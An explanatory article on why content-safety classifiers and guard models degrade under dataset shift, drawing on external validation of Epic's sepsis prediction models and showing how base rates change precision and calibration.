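# Why safety classifiers degrade when deployed to populations unlike their training data

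## What a safety classifier does and how its accuracy is measured

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, and sometimes images, for harm, so that a service can block high-scoring content, flag it or send it for review. News sites run these classifiers on readers' comments, chat platforms run them on members' messages, and chatbot companies run them on both users' requests and the chatbot's replies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of moderation a standard component of deployed language-model systems.

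Many services (deployers) run a safety classifier built by a vendor on their own users' messages. The vendor usually publishes error rates measured on its own test set. The deployer's users (the deployment population) may write in another language, insult each other in different ways, or send far less abuse than the test set contained. The error rates can then change, and the deployer can no longer use the vendor's figures to predict how many harmless messages the classifier will stop or how many threats it will let through.

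### From text to action

Suppose a reader posts "People like you should be run out of this town" under a news story. The site's classifier gives the comment a harassment score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the score is above the site's threshold of 0.5, the site's software acts, for example by deleting the comment or holding it for a moderator to review. If the threshold had been 0.8, the software would have published the comment immediately.

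Real services return more than one number. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, gives a score in each of thirteen categories, a yes or no for each category, and one overall flag. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A developer might filter the content, send it to a human reviewer, or take steps against the account. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and warns that rules based on the old scores may then need recalibration, which means adjusting scores or thresholds without changing the model.

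Classifier scores mean different things in different products. Google Cloud's developer guide *moderating text* describes its score as the likelihood that a text belongs to a category, regardless of severity. "The robot punched me" may score higher for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second one worse. Amazon's filter, according to AWS's *Score definitions*, returns one of six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1) for how closely a text matches a category's definition. So a threshold of 0.6 that works well with one product has no particular meaning in another.

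### Keyword lists, toxicity scorers and guard models

The oldest kind of classifier is a keyword list. It reports only whether a text matches, without a score, and a deployer can adjust it only by changing the words or the matching rule. The chat platform Discord offers one, called AutoMod, to every community on its service. Moderators can switch on ready-made lists of slurs, sexual terms and severe profanity, or write their own. They choose whether a match blocks the message or alerts them, and a match on one of their own terms can also temporarily suspend the sender. Adding an asterisk widens a term, so "cat\*" also catches "cat-sitter" and "\*ana\*" catches "bananas". Custom lists work in any language, but the ready-made ones exist only in English.

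A toxicity scorer is a model trained on many thousands of comments that people have labeled as toxic or not. It scores new text by how closely it resembles the toxic comments. The best-known is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It scores each short text in isolation, without knowing who wrote it or to whom. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move elsewhere. Open models of the same type remain available, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tests one of them, with a default threshold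 of 0.5, alongside a keyword list and three guard models.

A guard model is a safety classifier built on a language model that usually checks a chatbot's prompts and replies. Meta made *Llama Guard 3 8B* by further training one of its general language models to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the answer is "unsafe", to list the categories of harm it has found. Meta lists fourteen categories and eight languages. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron model, which Singh and colleagues describe, covers twelve languages, also reads images, and accepts a custom policy, which is a set of rules the deployer writes for the model to judge messages against.

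A guard model answers in words, so the score has to come from one step earlier. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a raw number (a logit) to every candidate for the next position. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual conversion. With $z_u$ for the logit of "unsafe" and $z_s$ for that of "safe",

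$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}$$

If $z_u$ is 2 and $z_s$ is 1, the score is about 0.73, which the deployer can compare with any threshold. A deployer who reads only the word the model writes is in effect using a threshold of 0.5, because the model normally writes whichever of the two words has the larger logit.

### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 messages that human annotators have already sorted into harmful and harmless, and run a classifier over them. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

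| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of messages that are truly harmful, meaning that annotators judged them harmful. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

Suppose a classifier screens 100 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones, and flags 60 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 60%. The miss rate is the other 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 10%. Medical papers tend to report specificity instead, which is the share of harmless messages that it does not flag, here 90%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 60 of 150, or 40%.

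People who receive threats care about sensitivity, people who write harmless messages care about the false-positive rate, and moderators who review flagged messages care about precision. In this example, more than half of the flagged messages are harmless. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, but precision is calculated from both, so it also depends on the base rate.

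Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when harm is rare. Here it is 870 of 1,000, or 87%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and ignores the harmless messages that the classifier correctly left unflagged. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false flags and the missed harmful messages. Here that is 120 / (120 + 90 + 40), or 0.48. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does.

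All of these measures are calculated at a single threshold. Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer messages, which lowers both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, and lowering it does the reverse. To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

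The table has only two levels, flagged and not flagged, but that is enough to calculate an AUC. The harmful message ranks higher when the classifier flags it and passes the harmless one, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The two tie when the classifier flags both or neither, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. This equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, known as balanced accuracy, which Sabadin and colleagues use for their keyword list because the list produces no scores to rank. If the classifier gives finer scores, most of those ties will break one way or the other, and the error rates in this table only narrow the true AUC to somewhere between 0.54 and 0.96.

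### Good ranking without good calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match real frequencies, so about 80% of the messages that score 0.8 should be harmful. Checking this requires the actual scores, which the table does not include. Suppose each of the 150 flagged messages scored 0.8 and each of the other 850 scored 0.1. Only 40% of the flagged messages and just under 5% of the others are harmful, so both scores are about twice the actual rate.

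Halving every score, to 0.4 and 0.05, makes calibration nearly perfect. The AUC stays at exactly 0.75 because the ranking of the messages does not change. A deployer who kept the threshold at 0.5 would flag nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would reproduce the original table.

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If it gave all 1,000 messages a score of 0.1, its calibration would be perfect, since 10% of them are harmful, but its AUC would be 0.5 because the scores wouldn't separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

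Medical statisticians have worried about this distinction for longer than people who build safety classifiers. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, point out that a model can rank patients well while its risk estimates are too high for all of them. The crudest of the several checks they describe compares the average score with the overall rate, which are 20.5% and 10% in the example (before halving). Dividing the real number of cases by the predicted number gives the observed-to-expected ratio, here 100 / 205 or about 0.49, and values below 1 mean the model overestimates. The calibration slope checks whether the spread of the scores is right. Its target is 1, and a lower value means the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

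Papers on guard models more often report the expected calibration error. Liu and colleagues define it by sorting predictions into bins by the model's confidence, measuring the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. The error for the unhalved scores is roughly 0.1.

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability even if no one has checked that it behaves like one. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Hardly any real comment section has that balance. Researchers who used Perspective then chose a threshold for each study, often without explaining their choice.

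### Internal and external validation

The source of the test messages matters as much as the choice of accuracy measure. In medicine, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) distinguish internal from external validation in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Internal validation uses the same population that supplied the training data, for instance by setting aside some of the patients before training. External validation uses new patients, either from the same place at a later time (temporal validation) or from somewhere else (geographic validation).

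For a safety classifier, internal validation might mean training on 80% of a newspaper's comments and testing on the other 20%. This test shows whether the model has learned something general about those comments or only memorised its examples. It cannot show how the model will do on a football forum in another country, because neither part includes messages from that forum. Testing on the forum's messages would be external validation, as would testing on the same newspaper's comments from three years later.

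A good external result on the football forum does not show that a classifier will work elsewhere, though. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external study a snapshot of one place and period, and they object to calling any model "externally valid" because of one. Vendors sometimes acknowledge this limit, as when Singh and colleagues tell users of their guard model to audit it against their own policies, user populations and deployment contexts.

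### Three ways a population can differ

A classifier can fail an external test for different reasons. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) groups these reasons by which probability distribution has changed. If X is the message and Y is whether it is harmful, then P(X) describes which messages appear and P(Y) gives the base rate of harmful messages.

| What differs | Technical name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
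|---|---|---|---|---|
| The messages look different | Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X): a given message is as likely to be harmful as before | A classifier that learned from English comments meets Hindi in Latin letters |
| Harm is more or less common | Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y): harmful messages look as they did, and so do harmless ones | A forum starts vetting new members, and abuse falls from 5% of posts to 1% |
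| The same message counts as harmful in one place and not in another | Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the pure case | A joke about the king is satire on one country's forum and breaks the rules on another's |

Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and, mostly in medicine, "prevalence shift". *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats the three names as interchangeable. It also gives a medical example of concept shift, where the correct label for the same image changes. Doctors once labelled a hazy pattern on a chest X-ray bacterial pneumonia, but after 2020 they might label the same pattern COVID-19.

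The distinction is useful because each change affects different metrics. Under pure label shift, the classifier sees the same kinds of harmful and harmless messages in new proportions, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, but its precision and calibration change. González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two populations with different base rates.

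Covariate shift can harm a classifier because real classifiers learn the right answers only for kinds of messages with enough training examples, and they extrapolate to the rest. When a kind of message that was scarce in training becomes common in use, sensitivity and the false-positive rate can both get worse, and so can the ranking of messages by score.

Concept shift is the hardest of the three to deal with, because it changes which label is correct for the same text. A classifier that reproduced its annotators' judgements perfectly would still make errors in a place where people judge differently. Collecting more text from that place would not help until someone who knows the local norms had labelled it.

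Deployments rarely involve only one of these changes. A filter moved from American news comments to a Kenyan chat app probably faces all three, and the deployer can't tell from a drop in precision alone whether the cause is fewer threats, more slang that was missing from the training data, or a different idea of what counts as a threat. To distinguish these causes, the deployer needs a sample of the new messages, labeled by people who know how the app's users talk.

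## What happened when medical prediction models were tested in new hospitals

Hospitals buy prediction models from vendors, much as websites buy safety classifiers, and medical researchers have spent years testing those models on patients who were not in the vendors' data. One of the best-documented cases is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the death rate, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious.

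### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, held about 41% of the inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). In 2018 Epic released a sepsis prediction model that runs inside this software. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record (lab results, medications, age and so on) and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 100. The score is updated every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when it reaches the hospital's threshold.

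Epic built this first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. Epic's documentation listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis developed in 6.6% of the stays, or roughly 2,500. At a threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, so it flagged about 840 of those stays and missed about 1,700. Its false-positive rate was 17%, so it also flagged about 6,100 stays without sepsis. Of all the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis.

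Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and left the AUC at 0.63.

A better defence came from one of the Michigan researchers. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, reports his view that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Some evidence suggests that the definition accounts for part of the gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports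 that another team, Cull and colleagues, defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, which is the top of Epic's range. But Cull's patients were different too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Later tests of version 1 mostly gave results similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and over 900,000 patients, and got an AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single network, and their AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a test at one of them would have been a poor guide to how the model performed at another. At the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of patients), the model ranked patients barely better than chance. At the two where it was rarest (under 5%), the AUC was 0.72.

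*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported the lowest sensitivity, 14.7%, with a precision of 7.6%. The study covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. It used Epic's recommended threshold of 6 and counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within six hours. Among visits with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

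Most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, and Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences from Epic's original patients contributed to the poor result. Their evidence is weak because they don't report sensitivity separately for each group. They also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so their data can't be used to separate the effect of different patients from the effect of a different definition.

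### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees. Each hospital can tune this version by refitting its internal parameters on the hospital's own past records. Unlike recalibration, tuning changes the model itself. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to tune it. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still ran version 1.

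*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test so far and has the same lead author as the 2021 study. It covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers used the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

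| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site on the same patients. It also did better at Emory and MetroHealth than in Epic's own tests, which gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Even version 1 reached 0.84 at its best site in this study, slightly above the range Epic had once advertised for it. External results are sometimes better than the developer's own because a new population can be easier to predict than the old one.

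The table makes the model look better than it was for patients at these hospitals, partly because the study left out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up between 10% of sepsis cases (Emory) and 30% (Michigan). If they are counted as missed, the share of all sepsis cases flagged at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

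The alerts were also live. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, among other criteria, and an alert could prompt those orders and so help create the label it was scored against. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the overall rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch and that all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1, so the effect is probably small.

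### Why one hospital cannot copy another's threshold

In the study, 60% of sepsis patients at Emory reached a score of 37 or more before sepsis set in, while at Michigan the score that 60% reached was only 14. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have flagged fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients, and possibly far fewer. Staff might well have welcomed the drop in alerts, and nothing on the ward would have revealed the mistake. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more sepsis but had more false alarms than the 6% in the table.

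A vendor's default threshold has the same problem. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for an initial evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three Boston-area hospitals that used version 2 without tuning. Sensitivity was 62% and precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. The same threshold would have been well above the one needed for 60% sensitivity at Michigan and well below the one needed at Emory.

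Part of this spread probably comes from the tuning, which left each hospital with a slightly different model, so a score of 25 may not mean the same thing at two hospitals. But thresholds also fail to transfer when every site runs the same formula. Patel and colleagues list two studies of another Epic model, which predicts death within a year. At a threshold of 45, it flagged 63% of the patients who died in a study of metastatic cancer and 23% of those who died in a study of people aged 65 or older. The false-positive rate was 30% in the cancer patients and 2% in the older people.

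The best threshold can differ even between groups of patients in one hospital system. Dutta and colleagues tested a tuned version 2 across the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and false positives was 9 for all patients together and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

### The record beyond sepsis

Some of Epic's other models held up better on average. Its deterioration index, which predicts emergency transfers to intensive care and deaths on the ward, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients, to 0.85. The end-of-life model's AUC fell from 0.89 in Epic's tests to 0.76 in outside tests.

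Radiology has the largest collection of such comparisons, because so many teams have trained models to read scans. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies and found 77 that allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77 studies, the loss was 10% or less. Kelly and colleagues suspect that teams with bad external results often don't publish them, so the true average may be worse.

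Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) found a similar pattern in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, which reviewed 86 algorithms. More than 80% did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. The two reviews probably share some studies, so their findings are not fully independent.

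An average can also hide which kind of error increased. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reviewed models that look for broken bones and found almost the same specificity in studies with internal and external test data (0.91 and 0.92). Sensitivity was 0.94 in the internal group and 0.85 in the external one, so the miss rate was more than twice as high in the external group. Checking only for false alarms would not have revealed this difference. The two groups contain different products, so the gap doesn't show how much any one product's performance fell when it was tested on external data.

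For a hospital deciding whether to trust a particular model, the spread of results across studies is more useful than the average. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a review of models for diagnosing lupus, gives an extreme example. Average sensitivity was 0.92 in studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for the external group, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. The next hospital therefore has almost no basis in these studies for predicting what sensitivity it will get.

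Most models are never tested this way. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of models that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, brain scans, handwriting and other signals. The median accuracy was 95.3%. Only 20 of the studies had tested their model on an independent group or dataset, and only ten of those gave figures that allowed a comparison. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. Ten self-selected studies are not enough to estimate the usual loss, as the reviewers say, but some of the losses were very large.

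One handwriting model had a balanced accuracy of about 82% in its internal test. When the researchers held out one language at a time and tested the model on that language, its balanced accuracy fell to between 38% and 65%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model did worse than chance on at least one language. A plausible explanation is that it had learned writing habits specific to its training languages, and that these led to wrong predictions in other languages. A voice model in the same review fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78 when its developers tested it across different collections of recordings.

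Sometimes a model's accuracy was overstated before it was tested in a new hospital. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a critique of brain-scan models whose developers had split individual image slices, rather than patients, between training and test sets. The model could then recognize a patient it had already seen. Splitting by patient reduced the measured accuracy from near 100% to about 67%, without any change of hospital. The same could happen in moderation if messages by one abusive user, or copies of one insult, appear in both the training and test sets.

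### Why the results changed

#### Case mix

The best-supported cause is case mix, the kinds of patients a hospital treats. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Version 2 followed a similar pattern, doing worst at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres, and best at Emory and MetroHealth, where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

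The AUC depends on how hard the sick and the healthy are to tell apart. Patients with sepsis are easier to distinguish from people with sprained ankles than from intensive care patients with failing kidneys, so the AUC can fall when the patients without sepsis are sicker, even if the model treats every fact about them exactly as before. Dutta and colleagues saw this inside one health system, where the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

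The overall AUC can therefore make a model look better than it is. More than two thirds of the Mass General Brigham patients went home from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 across all patients, but 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department, who had most of the sepsis. The same could happen to a safety classifier even if language and norms stayed the same. If its test set consists of threats and messages like "see you at six", it will separate the two very well, but it will do worse on a political forum where the harmless posts are angry too.

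#### Recording practice

A model's only information about a patient is what staff record and when they record it. Hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process blood for a count, which is one reason the share of sepsis cases excluded from the four-system study varied so much. A patient could get a usable score at one hospital while a patient with an identical infection at another got none.

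A measurement's usefulness for prediction also varies with the setting. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, in one hospital, 95.1% of the recorded variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that difference may reflect the number of patients in each department, since smaller samples produce fewer significant results. The study's machine-learning models also maintained their performance across departments better than simple scoring rules did, so a model that combines many variables can still be useful when the individual signals are weaker.

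#### Predictors that reveal what clinicians already suspect

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score could partly mean that a doctor had already noticed the problem. Such a model looks accurate in a retrospective test but gives doctors little new information in practice.

Kamran and colleagues checked for this at Michigan by keeping only the scores from before treatment began. The AUC of version 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A model like this is also prone to fail at a new hospital, because its performance depends on how quickly the doctors there act on their suspicions.

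Version 2 is better in this respect, but how much better depends on the test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues conclude that they saw no significant loss in performance before clinical recognition. But under the definition they had used to train the model, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they are worried about sepsis.

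A moderation system that takes user reports as an input can develop the same dependence. It would look accurate on a platform whose members report abuse quickly, but the reports would be mostly missing or misleading where people rarely report anything or where a hostile majority reports its victims.

#### The definition of the outcome

Sepsis has more than one official definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores. Sepsis-3, which is common in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The definition the US government uses to judge hospital quality gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. The public-health surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.

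Changing the definition moved the AUC by 0.09, even though the patients and the model stayed the same. In the other study, the AUC differed by 0.10 across the four health systems. A change of definition can evidently matter about as much as a change of hospital, so a vendor's figure and a local one are hard to compare unless both use the same definition.

#### The unit of counting

Epic's sepsis model scores each patient many times, so researchers have to decide what counts as one prediction. The usual method takes each patient's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 with this method. They then evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

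They argue that the usual method is also biased. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and it ignores any false alarms these patients set off before those eight hours. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, so it compares different periods. The gap isn't always this large. In the four-system study, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.85 when calculated for a twelve-hour window and 0.82 to 0.92 when calculated by patient.

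Content moderation has a close parallel. A vendor that counts an abusive user as caught when the classifier flags any one of fifty messages will report a much higher sensitivity than a vendor that counts each message separately. The per-message figure is probably more relevant to the person receiving the abuse, because a classifier can catch the user and still miss forty-nine of the messages.

### What carries over to harm classifiers

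Safety classifiers can be tested with almost the same study design. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a model silently before anyone acts on its output, and the teams at Mass General Brigham and in the Boston-area hospitals did so. Their software scored current patients without showing the scores to anyone on the wards, and the researchers later compared the scores with what happened to the patients. A chat platform can do the same by scoring its messages for a few weeks without blocking any, then comparing the scores with a locally labelled sample. Silent scoring also keeps the classifier from influencing its own test, which was the worry about the live alerts in the four-system study.

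The distinction between ranking and calibration also applies here. Version 2 ranked patients reasonably well in all four systems, but the thresholds of 14 and 37 show why it wasn't ready to use as delivered. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might have missed this. Dutta and colleagues add that a score of 60 from this model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

The comparison between medical models and safety classifiers is weaker when it comes to how outcomes are labelled. Doctors do not agree on a single definition of sepsis, as the three definitions above show, but each definition is a written rule about cultures, drugs and organ function. Two hospitals that apply the same rule to the same record should therefore get the same answer. Harassment labels depend on local judgement, so a platform that finds a drop in accuracy also has to consider whether its own labels are part of the cause.

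Hospitals also have a much better chance than chat platforms of finding the cases their models miss. A patient the model failed to flag usually gets sicker, and the treatment leaves a record. Some misses still go uncounted, because the Sepsis-3 definition leaves out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics. If a chat platform's classifier misses a threat and the recipient quietly leaves, the platform has no record that anything went wrong.

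Medical models and text classifiers also differ in their inputs. A potassium level means much the same in Cleveland as in Atlanta, but most of the words in a Swahili message may be absent from an English classifier's training data. The 6% average loss in radiology is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a text filter will lose in another language. The handwriting model, whose accuracy fell to near or below chance in some languages, is probably the closer parallel, although it comes from a single study of a different task.

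Finally, users can deliberately evade a harm classifier. Someone whose insult gets blocked can respell it and try again within a minute, and can tell others what worked. Doctors may change their behaviour in response to sepsis alerts, but patients don't adjust their blood pressure to avoid triggering them. An external validation of a harm classifier may therefore go out of date much sooner than one of a sepsis model, even if the platform, its language and its rules stay the same.

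## How a different rate of harm changes what a score means

A classifier can become much less useful in a new place just because harm is rarer there, even if nobody evades it and people write exactly as they did in its test set. Sepsis rates in the four-system study ranged from 1.8% to 6.4%. Rates of harm online vary more widely. Half of a vendor's test set may be harmful, compared with fewer than one in a hundred messages on an ordinary platform.

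### Precision falls with the base rate

Take N messages with a base rate of p. The classifier correctly flags p × sensitivity × N messages and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR × N, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

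Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of 100,000 messages are harmful, it flags 9,000 harmful messages and 4,500 harmless ones, and its precision is 67%. If only 0.5% are harmful, it flags 450 harmful messages and 4,975 harmless ones, and its precision is 8%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, though a moderator looking at the second set of flagged messages might think the classifier was broken.

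| Base rate | Precision | False flags per correct flag | FPR needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 5.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 11 | 0.45% |
| 0.05% | 0.9% | 111 | 0.045% |

As harm gets rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall almost in proportion to keep precision steady. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence against deception that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If only 0.1% are attacks, it has to cut wrongful interruptions to 0.1% of benign interactions to keep about the same precision.

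The AUC does not show this, because it compares one harmful item with one harmless item, however rare harmful items are. *Learning from drops* (Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical blood test for cancer with an AUC of 0.90. At a threshold with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, screening 1,000 people, 1% of whom have cancer, would give about 6 true positives and 50 false positives.

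When harm is rare, a better model can help reviewers only a little. The guard model in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) catches 78.6% of harmful requests at a threshold that flags at most 5% of the safe ones in its test, and the best rival catches 66.1%. If those rates held on a service where 1% of requests were harmful, about 14% of the requests Iris flagged would be harmful, compared with about 12% for the rival. Iris would miss much less harm, but reviewers would see nearly the same proportion of false alarms.

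Some kinds of harm are much rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares detecting such rare signs to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. An estimated 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, seven times the share of messages.

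A deployer can sometimes raise the base rate by checking only where harm is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the inputs checked. A chat platform could similarly score only first messages between strangers, if most of its threats arrive that way.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

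A deployer can also correct the scores themselves. The correction is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. For a message with score s, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often harmful messages get this score than harmless ones do. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. If harmful messages look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is the same too. Only the prior odds differ, so

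$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives an equivalent rule for any number of categories and applies it without retraining the classifier.

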